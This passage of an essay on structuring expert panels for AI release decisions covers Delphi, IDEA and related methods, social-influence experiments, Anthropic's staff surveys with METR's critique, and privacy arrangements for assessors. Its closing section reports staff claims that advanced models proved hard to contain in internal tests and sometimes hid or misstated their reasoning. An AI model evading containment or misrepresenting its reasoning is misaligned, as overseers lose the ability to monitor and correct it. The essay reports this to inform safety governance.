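The engineer should give a range as well as a single number. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had each expert give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Letting experts set their own limits and then say how sure they are is meant to reduce overconfidence. Since the filter will either break or not, the engineer can think of the range around his probability as where his best guess might end up if he studied the filter for another month.

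He might write that his best guess is 20% and that he is 80% sure of a range from 8% to 45%. His main reason might be that three of the attacks in the file nearly worked after only a day's effort. He might also write that he would lower his guess to 10% if the two hired hackers failed. That last sentence may be the most useful one on the page, because the chief executive can see from it what he could learn by waiting a few weeks.

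### Four ways to collect the answers

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* during the Cold War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe it as a series of detailed questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" between rounds. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360.

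In a Delphi study, a coordinator sends experts a question, collects their answers and sends back a summary without names, instead of having them debate face to face. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) uses four questionnaires. Anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers must reconsider or defend it, and the others can then take that defence into account. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the answers usually converge, mostly between the first and second rounds, so a company short of time could stop after two.

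Experts' answers can converge without getting closer to the truth, and nobody has been able to check the answer about the bombs. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested groups on questions with known answers and found that they did become more accurate. He also found that the more the first answers differed, the further the group's first estimate tended to be from the truth. The chief executive should therefore see the first answers, because a wide spread is a warning and later rounds will make it look smaller.

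RAND later published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which concluded that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had put it on a sound scientific footing. In Delphi, only people with unusual answers have to defend them, which is a particular weakness for a release panel. If the biologist is the only one worried, she has to write an extra page, while the seven who agree with each other do not. The coordinator should ask everyone for reasons.

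In the *nominal group technique*, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, the members meet in one room and first write down their ideas in silence, so at that stage they are a group in name only. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time until nobody has any left, while someone writes the ideas on a board. The group discusses the list to make sure everyone understands it, and then each member ranks the ideas privately. A company could use this a few weeks before a release to decide which dangers to ask about. It is less suitable for estimating a probability, because it produces a ranked list.

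The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a form of Delphi with a group discussion between two rounds of estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out how to use it for AI. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses the points on which its members differ most, to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate alone, and the coordinator combines the second estimates. Nobody has to agree with the others or change their first answer.

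The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two specialists in business strategy, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed the *mediating assessments protocol* in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019) to address a different problem. People often form an overall impression early and then let it shape how they judge every detail. An assessor who has decided that a model is safe may judge its filter to be stronger and attackers to be weaker than she otherwise would. Kahneman had met this problem in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where he asked interviewers to score recruits on separate traits before giving an overall opinion.

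In the protocol, the decision-maker first lists the aspects that matter. For a release, these might be what the model can do without a filter, how long the filter would hold, how soon the company would notice misuse and how quickly it could withdraw the model. People score each aspect separately, using only the evidence for that aspect, and the group discusses the scores one by one. Nobody says whether the model should be released until all the scores are in. The final judgment can still be intuitive and doesn't have to be the average of the scores.

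| Procedure | What people do alone | When they talk | What the decision-maker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer and revise over several rounds | Never directly | Estimates and reasons |
| Nominal group technique | List ideas, then rank them | Between listing and ranking | A ranked list |
| IDEA | Estimate twice | Between the two estimates | Estimates and reasons |
| Mediating assessments | Score each aspect | After scoring, one aspect at a time | Separate scores, then an overall view |

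A release panel could use the nominal group technique to choose its questions, the mediating assessments protocol to keep them separate, and IDEA to collect two rounds of answers to each. IDEA is better than pure Delphi for collecting the answers because release assessors have different expertise, and a virologist can explain a laboratory step to an engineer faster in conversation than in a questionnaire.

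### What happens when people see each other's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment in favour of separate estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, each student in a cubicle, and paid them for close answers to trivia questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006 (198). Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer on some questions, all twelve answers on others, and no answers on the rest.

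When the students saw other people's answers, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up further from the middle of the group's answers. The researchers gave a group 6 points if half its answers were below the truth and half above, and 0 if all twelve were on the same side of it. Groups whose members had seen each other's answers scored about one point lower. Even so, those members felt more confident than students who hadn't seen anyone else's answers.

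Their confidence wasn't entirely foolish. Lorenz and colleagues use a formula that explains why:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the group's average + spread of the answers

The spread is the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. If the spread shrinks while the group's error stays the same, the individual answers must have become more accurate on average. Each student had some reason to feel more confident, but someone relying on the whole group gained almost nothing and lost the disagreement that would have warned them to be careful.

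Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found a case in which exchanging answers helps. As in the Zurich experiment, people estimated quantities, such as the calories in a meal, and answered alone first. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an egalitarian network, where everyone had equal influence; a centralised network, where one person had far more influence than the others; or a control group, where people saw nobody else's answers. The group's estimates improved in the egalitarian network but tended to get worse in the centralised one.

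According to Becker and colleagues, the improvement occurred because people with better first answers tended to change them less. Other people's answers moved towards those better answers, and so did the average.

To see how the two experiments fit together, suppose that a filter would actually hold for 20 days. Five assessors first estimate 18, 20, 22, 40 and 60 days, and then see each other's answers.

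| How the assessors respond | New answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 18, 20, 22, 40, 60 | 32 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 25, 26, 27, 36, 46 | 32 |
| Only the two least accurate move halfway to the average | 18, 20, 22, 36, 46 | 28.4 |
| The others move halfway to a senior who said 60 | 39, 40, 41, 50, 60 | 46 |
| The others move halfway to a senior who said 20 | 19, 20, 21, 30, 40 | 26 |

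If all the experts move equally toward the group's average during discussion, their estimates get closer together, but the average is as wrong as before and the true answer is now outside their range. If the better-informed experts hold their positions while the others move toward them, the average improves. If a senior colleague dominates, the result depends on whether she is right.

Later work supports this reading. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how centralised the group is and how its first estimates are distributed. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that an informal discussion resembles a centralised network, presumably because a few people do most of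 the talking. If so, an ordinary meeting with the chief scientist is closer to the last two rows of the table than to Becker and colleagues' egalitarian network.

Discussion can still help after people have made separate judgments. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), Minson, Mueller and Larrick had pairs of people discuss an estimate either before or after each person made one alone. Pairs who discussed first did much worse, because they considered a narrower range of answers. Pairs who estimated separately first did at least as well as the average of their separate estimates. They did better than that average on questions where people could be wildly wrong, because they caught the worst mistakes when they talked.

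These experiments used questions with known answers, and most of the participants had no special knowledge and no superior present. Lorenz and colleagues excluded leaders and persuasion, and they found weaker effects on easier questions and among more confident people. An experienced virologist may therefore be harder to sway than a student guessing at crime statistics. But writing before talking takes little extra effort, and even in the studies where exchange helped, people answered alone first.

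### Experts estimating the risks of AI

Researchers have begun to use these procedures on AI risk. In their first study, Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. Eleven accepted and seven answered questions in full. The researchers then excluded two for misunderstanding. The experts worked in two groups on five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. They knew that forecasters had put criminals' chance of success without a language model at 25%.

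On the first puzzle, the estimates ranged from 25% to 75% before discussion and from 25.5% to 30% afterwards, mainly because the expert who had written 75% came down to 30%. A change that large may mean someone had misread the question, which a coordinator might never notice if the group had talked before writing down estimates.

Most changes were small. The five experts who remained throughout left 10 of their 25 estimates unchanged, and changed their estimates by about 2.5 percentage points on average. They may have had good reasons to stand firm, or been reluctant to abandon what they had just written.

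The bigger difference was between the groups. On the hardest puzzle, the three remaining members of one group ended at 70%, 70% and 75%, while both remaining members of the other ended at 38%. The first group thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that puzzles were too tidy to be much evidence about real malware. A company that had convened only one of the groups would have seen a panel in near agreement, and would not have known that an equally qualified group had agreed on a very different probability.

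With five people, nobody can tell how much of this gap came from the discussions and how much from who was in each group. The discussions probably contributed, because the experts discussed each puzzle before making their first estimate on the next, so only their first estimates on the first puzzle were fully separate. One expert explained a first estimate on the last puzzle by referring to what the group had said earlier. A release panel should collect everyone's first answers to all the questions before discussing any of them. It should also vary the order of the questions, since some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each harder puzzle.

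The second study, by Murray and colleagues, was much more demanding. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine estimated how much AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The attack model had ten parts and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per person per round, with ranges and reasons. The researchers dropped some of the estimates to save time. The experts worked alone, met online to discuss their differences, and then estimated again.

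The experts' answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of criminals who would try, than on probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for criminals without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that figure. A coordinator can easily query mistakes like this if people have written their answers down.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they arguably should if everyone has the same evidence. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another, averaging 0.38. A release panel shouldn't treat a low correlation as a fault, because its members don't all have the same knowledge. If the only biologist disagrees strongly with the others on a biology question and still gives a narrow range, she may know more than they do.

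The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists as obstacles the shortage of experts who understand both AI development and the relevant danger, and the cost of consulting them. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as panellists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate such panels, and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios matched people's only moderately and leaned positive.

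In their second study, Murray and colleagues had one model play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the human experts' figure for the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also disagreed less than the real ones did, perhaps because all five shared one model's blind spots.

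### Five days with a panel of seven

Suppose the company has finished its tests and has five working days before the release decision. The biologist, the university virologist and a second outside biologist answer the biology question. The security engineer, the professional hacker and an employee who works on another product answer the filter question. The chief scientist answers both, so each question gets four separate answers. All seven panel members also advise on the release. The chief scientist writes her answers at the same time as everyone else and tells nobody what they are.

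The coordinator should write the questions before the five days begin, preferably before anyone has seen the test results. She could then use the two-stage file like this:

| Day | Assessors | Coordinator | Hours per assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read stage one and ask about unclear wording or missing facts | Sends written replies to everyone working on the same question | 6 |
| 2 | Finish reading and hand in first answers by 3 p.m. | Queries possible misunderstandings, stores the answers, then sends stage two | 6 |
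| 3 | Read stage two, with the testing teams' conclusions last; hand in updated answers and advice on the release | Puts all answers and reasons on one sheet | 6 |
| 4 | Read the sheet, discuss it for two hours, then write final answers alone | Arranges the discussion and collects the final answers | 4 |
| 5 | Stay available for questions | Gives the chief executive the first, updated and final answers by 10 a.m. | 1 |

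On the second day, the coordinator may find that the hacker put the chance of a broken filter at 90% and the engineer put it at 20%. She shouldn't tell either of them about the gap, but she can ask both to explain the question in their own words. If the hacker mistakenly thought that getting one answer past the filter counted as breaking it, he can correct his estimate before the discussion, and she keeps both his original and corrected estimates.

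The schedule takes about 160 hours of the assessors' time. It leaves no time for new tests, so if the panel finds on the third day that the biology test missed the hardest laboratory steps, the chief executive will have to either delay the decision or make it without that evidence.

If there is only one day, the company should keep the written question and the separate first answers, and shorten everything else. The assessors could read the most important evidence in the morning and write their answers before lunch, each with a best guess, a range, one reason and one thing that would change their mind. They could talk for an hour in the afternoon and then each write a final answer alone. The company would lose the second stage of the file and most of the checks for misunderstanding, and it should tell the chief executive about both losses. Very wide ranges at the end of the day are a good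 reason to take the other four days.

### What separation costs

The obvious drawback is delay. Murray and colleagues say that a full study like their second one takes "weeks or months" of skilled people's time. A company can reduce the delay by asking fewer questions and by starting while its tests are still running. It can also reuse the same questions for its next model, which would make the answers easier to compare.

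Numbers can also look more exact than they are. One expert in the first study estimated 25.1%, a tenth of a point above the starting figure, though nobody can judge criminals' prospects that finely. The second study advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers for now. A chief executive told "20%" may forget that the engineer also thought 8% and 45% were plausible. The coordinator should round the figures and always print the range beside them. But leaving numbers out wouldn't make the judgments any more certain. If the engineer wrote that a broken filter was "unlikely", one reader might take that to mean 2% and another 30%.

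The most serious drawback is that people first judge without knowing what their colleagues know. In the first study, an expert admitted that they might be overrating the last puzzle because they were bad at Java, the programming language it used. A colleague who knew Java could have helped in a minute. The biologist might likewise worry for two days about an answer that the virologist knows to be wrong. The coordinator can limit this by letting assessors request facts from each other through her on the first day, as long as nobody adds an opinion about the model. This won't fill every gap, so the first answers have to be provisional, and the chief executive shouldn't act on them until the assessors have had a chance to correct each other.

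## Whether privacy brings disagreement out or hides it

Having an assessor write his judgment separately keeps him from hearing other opinions too early, but he may still feel pressure from the people who will read it. The security engineer, who did not want to delay the launch, might put the chance of a broken filter at 20% if only the coordinator will see his name, and at 5% if the chief executive will see it too. Privacy can make him more honest, but it also makes it easier for someone to soften or misquote his opinion, because fewer people know what he said.

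### Four ways to give an opinion

The company could let the engineer talk to the chief executive alone. It could ask the engineer for a *confidential judgment*, where only the person collecting it knows who wrote it, or an *anonymous judgment*, where nobody can tell who wrote it. Or it could have him sign his page and show it to the whole panel.

| Arrangement | Who can punish the assessor | Who can misreport the judgment | Who learns that others share the doubt |
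|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one talk with the decision-maker | The decision-maker | The decision-maker | Only the decision-maker |
| Confidential judgment held by a coordinator | The coordinator, or anyone she tells | The coordinator | The coordinator, and the panel if she shares the results |
| Anonymous judgment | Nobody, unless the content gives the author away | Whoever counts or summarises the answers | Everyone who sees the results |
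| Signed judgment seen by all | Anyone on the panel, or the decision-maker | Hardly anyone, because the author would notice | Everyone |

The best choice depends mainly on whom the assessor is afraid of. If the engineer is afraid of annoying his colleagues, a private talk with the chief executive will help. If he fears for his bonus, that talk may be the worst of the four, because the chief executive controls the bonus. None of the four would help the biologist once the chief scientist had spoken, because she kept quiet out of trust.

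The last column matters because people with doubts often think they are alone. The biologist and the engineer each had a reason to object, but neither knew about the other, and eight private talks would not have changed that. If they had seen a list of all eight answers, even without names, each would have known that someone else objected too. They would then have had less to fear from speaking and more reason to take their own doubts seriously.

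Anonymity is hard to achieve in a group of eight. A written complaint about missing laboratory steps almost certainly comes from the biologist. Even a vote without comments can reveal who cast it. If all eight object, the chief executive knows how each of them voted. If only one objects, he can ask each of them whether the objection was theirs, and the other seven can honestly say no.

Anonymity also deprives the company of information. Nobody can ask the author what he meant, and the chief executive can't tell whether a worry about viruses comes from a virologist or from someone new to the subject. A confidential judgment avoids both problems, but it relies entirely on the coordinator.

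### Different stories in separate rooms

A chief executive may have good reasons to prefer meeting each assessor alone. People will say things in private that they would not write down. The executive can also ask follow-up questions, and no senior colleague is there to influence the answers.

But if the chief executive speaks to each expert privately, he is the only person who has heard everyone, and nobody can check what he passes on. Suppose the biologist tells him that the unfiltered model has a 30% chance of getting a beginner through the hardest laboratory steps. He answers that the engineer is confident in the filter, so her worry hardly matters, and she agrees to the release. An hour later, the engineer tells him there is a 20% chance that somebody will break the filter within 90 days. The chief executive replies that the biologist thinks the model is of little use to beginners, so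 a broken filter would do no great harm, and the engineer agrees too.

Each assessor has now approved the release because of a reassurance that the other never gave. If their two estimates are right and the risks are unrelated, there is a 6% chance that the model can help beginners and that people can get past its filter. Neither assessor has accepted that combined risk, because neither has heard about it, yet the chief executive can truthfully tell the board that both approved.

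He may not have meant to deceive anyone. A busy person who wants to launch might hear "a one-in-five chance" and remember "fairly confident". He also tells each assessor what the earlier ones said, so the seventh hears a summary of the first six, and a cascade can form even though the panel never met.

The company can keep the benefits of private talks and remove most of the danger. Each assessor should write down a judgment before the talk. Afterwards the chief executive should write a few lines on what he heard and send them to the assessor to correct. If he wants to tell the engineer what the biologist thinks, he should show the engineer what she wrote. This makes the talks less private, so assessors should be able to tell the coordinator or a board member anything they can't put on paper.

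### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has published enough about one series of staff surveys for outsiders to trace staff opinions from the questionnaire to the official result. The surveys concern a danger threshold the company calls AI R&D-4, at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that such a model might speed up AI progress so much that the company's risk assessment methods could no longer keep up.

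Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model, explains who decided whether the model needed stronger protection. One team tested the model and wrote a report, which a second team reviewed and criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, received both the report and the criticism and made the final decision. The staff survey was part of the evidence.

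| Model | Staff asked | Answers about replacing an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | None said yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | None said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none said it crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | At first, 11 said a replacement was unlikely within three months, 3 said likely and 2 said already possible; after follow-up, Anthropic reported 0 of 16 |
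| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 18 | One said Anthropic already had a replacement |

The first surveys were very small but careful. The four people who assessed Opus 4 each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, took notes and kept transcripts. Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. It had decided in advance to count the survey as evidence against the danger if fewer than half said yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

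Anthropic kept the same rule for Sonnet 4.5. Six of the seven participants estimated how much more productive the model made them, and their answers ranged from 15% to about 100%. The rule was lenient. When Anthropic applied it to a survey of 18 employees about Opus 4.5, the result would still have counted as reassuring if eight of them had said the model could replace a junior colleague. A chief executive would surely want to know more if eight of their own researchers thought this. However, Anthropic described the survey as new and the rule as likely to change.

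The surveys do not show a clean trend, because Anthropic changed both the respondents and the question. For Opus 4.5, it recruited mostly from the 30 employees who made the most use of Claude Code, its programming tool. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from general research and maintenance, since heavy users might do the kinds of work that are easiest to automate. It also changed the question to whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a replacement within three months, given better *scaffolding* (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). That is an easier standard for a model to meet than automating the job today.

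The survey mattered much more by then. Opus 4 had scored well below the danger level on most automated tests, so the four opinions only supported what the scores already suggested. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the tests that they could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic wrote that its determination rested "primarily" on the survey, and that its case was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It also no longer fixed a rule in advance, saying only that it would expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all areas of the company's research.

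One of 18 participants in the survey on Mythos Preview, a more capable model, thought that Anthropic already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a collection of passages posted online. Anthropic published the survey results alongside examples of where the model fell short of its research staff. The examples are a useful addition because readers can evaluate them for themselves, which they can't do with a vote.

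Later in the year Anthropic relied on comparisons between models. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 said that the model did not go beyond what the company's most capable model could do. In June, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. With such comparisons, the company does not have to poll its staff about each smaller model. But if it misjudged Mythos 5, it might repeat the mistake with every model it compares with Mythos 5.

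### What happened to five answers

In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of the 16 employees at first said that a replacement was likely within three months or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five directly, which was reasonable because several had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic wrote that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the main summary that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become a replacement.

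METR saw this survey's questions and private summaries of the follow-up conversations when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. In an appendix to the second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR explains that one of the five employees never gave a direct answer that the model fell short of the threshold.

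Anthropic had told METR this itself, adding that the employee "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it means the employee did not answer the question asked, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the reply as a negative answer. METR thought a more accurate summary would say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear in a revised report, so it dropped the objection from its second version.

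The lowest option on the questionnaire was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. That wide range leaves more uncertainty about the result than the missing answer does. All sixteen people could have thought there was a 40% chance that the model would soon replace a junior researcher, and the result would still have been 0 of 16. An employee who changed their answer from "likely" to "unlikely" might have moved only from 55% to 45%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

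METR also thought the questionnaire might have influenced people's answers. Its title and opening line included the statement that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and the main question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees who read this learned what the company expected just before giving their opinions. METR rated the problem as minor, and nobody has tested how much neutral wording would have changed the answers.

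METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

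Anthropic deserves some credit for making it possible for outsiders to discuss this. It published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 in the detailed part of the system card, and it told METR about the missing answer although it could have vetoed the review. But a busy reader would probably stop at the summary, where the number of dissenting answers had dropped from five to zero.

### Why asking only the outliers biases the count

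Some people will misread any survey question, and asking them what they meant can correct the mistake. But if the company asks only those who gave the worrying answer, it won't catch people who gave the reassuring answer by mistake.

Suppose 20 employees answer a similar question. Five think the model could replace a junior researcher, and 15 don't. If one in five people in each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box, one of the five ticks "no" and three of the 15 tick "yes".

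| Whom the company questions afterwards | Final number of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 |
| Only those who said yes | 4 |
| Everyone | 5 |
| Only those who said yes, and one of them gives in to pressure | 3 |

Questioning the outliers brings the result closer to the truth in this example, since 4 is nearer to 5 than 7 is. But it can lower the count and not raise it, because nobody checks for employees who ticked "no" by mistake. In the Opus 4.6 survey, follow-up could have left anywhere from zero to five worried employees.

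Pressure adds to the bias. An employee who gets a personal message about her answer can guess that it was unwelcome, and the easiest reply is to say she misunderstood. METR warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic's staff had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

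To remedy this, someone with no stake in the result could ask all sixteen participants to explain the question in their own words, without telling anyone whether their answer was unusual. At ten minutes each, the conversations would take less than three hours. If there isn't time for everyone, she could draw some names at random from each side. She should also look for contradictions on both sides. One participant in the Opus 4.6 survey reported a productivity gain of 700%. If that person also ticked "unlikely", she would have as much reason to ask about those two answers as about the ones Anthropic noticed.

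The company should then publish the first answers, the final answers and the number of people who didn't reply to the follow-up, all in one sentence of the summary. For Opus 4.6, the sentence would have been "Five of 16 participants first said yes; after we contacted them, four said no and one did not answer directly."

Anthropic knew whom to contact for the follow-up, so the survey was not anonymous. Anonymity would have protected the five from any pressure, but then nobody could have found out that some of them had a different threshold in mind. A confidential survey run by somebody outside the chain of command could have protected them and still allowed the follow-up.

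### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The US central bank offers evidence on what happens when private arguments become public. Its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, used to tape its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and many members assumed that nobody kept a full record. In October 1993 they learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee then began publishing transcripts five years after each meeting.

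Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to compare meetings before and after the change. They looked at members' objections in discussion as well as their formal votes, because a central banker may argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Once members knew that the public would eventually read their words, they became less likely to voice disagreement with chairman Alan Greenspan's proposed interest rate.

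A simple comparison of the periods before and after 1993 can mislead, because the economy changed too, and there may have been less to argue about afterward. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) therefore compares newer members with more experienced ones over the same period. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more, while a calmer economy should affect both groups in much the same way. The researchers used software to sort the members' speech into topics and measure how it changed.

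The researchers found that newer members seemed to come better prepared and used more figures when they discussed the economy. But these members also became more cautious in the policy debate, with less of the back-and-forth in which people test each other's arguments. The researchers then measured a member's influence by whether other members later spoke about the topics that member had raised. On that measure, the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from greater conformity.

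The two studies are compatible, because a person who expects an audience may prepare more and still avoid contradicting the chairman. Neither study shows whether publication led to better decisions on interest rates, which would be the most useful thing to know.

They are also weaker evidence about secrecy within a panel than they might seem. Greenspan and the other members had always been able to hear who disagreed with whom, and the reform only added outside readers. The closest parallel is an AI company that publishes its assessors' signed opinions, or expects to hand them to a court one day. An assessor who thinks outsiders will read her opinion may check her facts more carefully, but she may also leave out her most speculative worry, which could be the important one.

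A company could try to encourage preparation without caution by asking each assessor to write for one demanding reader who knows who she is, such as the coordinator or an outside biologist, and promising not to publish her name. This would keep her motive to do the work and remove much of her reason to be cautious, but the central-bank studies did not test that combination.

### Complaints that a computer might have made

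A promise of confidentiality works only if people believe it. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues tested a method that depends less on trust. They surveyed workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh by telephone and asked whether their managers had threatened or harassed them. In one version, a computer recorded a randomly chosen share of the answers as complaints, whatever the workers had said.

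If a manager sees a complaint next to a worker's name, the worker can say the computer put it there, and the manager can't prove otherwise. The researchers know how often the computer adds one, so they can subtract the expected number of false complaints from the total to estimate how many are real.

When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. With the built-in excuse, the estimates rose to about 6%, 7% and 14%. Having interviewers spend time building rapport with workers had no significant effect on reporting, nor did leaving workers' teams out of the survey.

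An excuse also makes it safer to lie, and the researchers could not check each complaint. But the rise was largest for physical and sexual harassment, which are probably the most dangerous things to report about a manager, so fear is a plausible explanation for the earlier silence. The effect could be much smaller in an AI company, because safety assessors give opinions about the future rather than report what happened to them, and they are likely to have better job prospects than garment workers. Nobody seems to have measured the effect there.

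### Twelve assessors are too few

A company might want to use the same method on its release panel. Suppose that 12 assessors answer "concerned" or "not concerned", and that a computer gives every answer a one-in-four chance of becoming "concerned" regardless of what the assessor chose. If a quarter of such experts are truly worried, the chance that any one answer ends up as "concerned" is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375

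The company can work backwards from the recorded answers:

estimated share of worried experts = (recorded share − 0.25) / 0.75

The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in this estimate, is:

√(0.4375 × 0.5625 / 12) / 0.75 ≈ 0.19

If three of the twelve are worried, the true share is 25%, but the estimate is typically off by about 19 percentage points, which is far too imprecise for a release decision. The most likely result in that case is five "concerned" answers. Even if nobody is worried, the computer will produce five or more about 16% of the time.

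This calculation treats the 12 assessors as a sample from a larger group of similar experts. If the chief executive wants to know only about these 12, and exactly three of them are worried, the computer can change only the other nine answers. The typical error is then about 14 percentage points, still nearly two people.

If the computer interfered less often, the chief executive would get a more precise estimate, but assessors would find it harder to deny a recorded "concerned". When the chance of interference is one in four, a recorded "concerned" is genuine 57% of the time, so an assessor can plausibly deny it. Reducing the chance to one in ten lowers the standard error from 19 points to 15, but a recorded "concerned" is then genuine 77% of the time, so a manager who suspected the assessor of giving that answer would usually be right.

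The only real way to reduce the standard error is to ask more people. With 175 respondents and the original one-in-four chance, it would be 5 percentage points. A company can't find 175 qualified virologists, but it may well have that many technical employees with an informed opinion about whether the launch is too early.

Even a perfect count of the experts' answers would omit their reasons, which the panel is meant to provide. The chief executive needs to know, for example, that the biology test skipped the hardest laboratory steps. When a computer randomly records an answer as "concerned", it can't give a reason like that without inventing it.

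### Privacy for a panel of seven

For the panel of seven with a five-day schedule, confidential judgments are probably the best of the four arrangements. The coordinator knows who wrote each page, so she can ask that assessor about a possible misunderstanding. The sheet she prepares for the other assessors and the chief executive gives the answers and reasons without names.

To keep the coordinator from changing answers, each assessor could choose a random code for her to print next to their answer. Each assessor can then check that their entry is there and says what they wrote. An assessor who finds a mistake should be able to report it to someone other than the coordinator, such as a member of the board's safety committee.

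The sheet better hides who wrote each answer if several people answer the same question. Four people answer the biology question in this panel, so a doubt about laboratory work could come from any of them, whereas in the original group of eight it could only have come from one person. The coordinator can also label the answer "biology" to show the chief executive that it comes from someone who knows the subject.

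The chief executive will sometimes have a good reason to ask who wrote a page, such as wanting the author to explain an alarming result in person. The company should agree beforehand that the coordinator will pass on the request and the author will decide whether to sign the page. An author who declines can answer questions in writing through the coordinator.

This arrangement fails if the chief executive can pressure the coordinator. Like the assessors, she should not depend on him for promotion. The board's committee could appoint her, or the company could hire an outside coordinator for several releases at a fixed fee.

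Some assessors, such as a famous professor with a permanent job elsewhere, can sign their pages without much risk. But the company should not ask the panel for volunteers to sign, because if five people sign and two don't, people will wonder what those two wrote.

### Doubts that reached a reporter

Staff who don't trust any internal arrangement may talk to a journalist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told Axios that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

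Some of the sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

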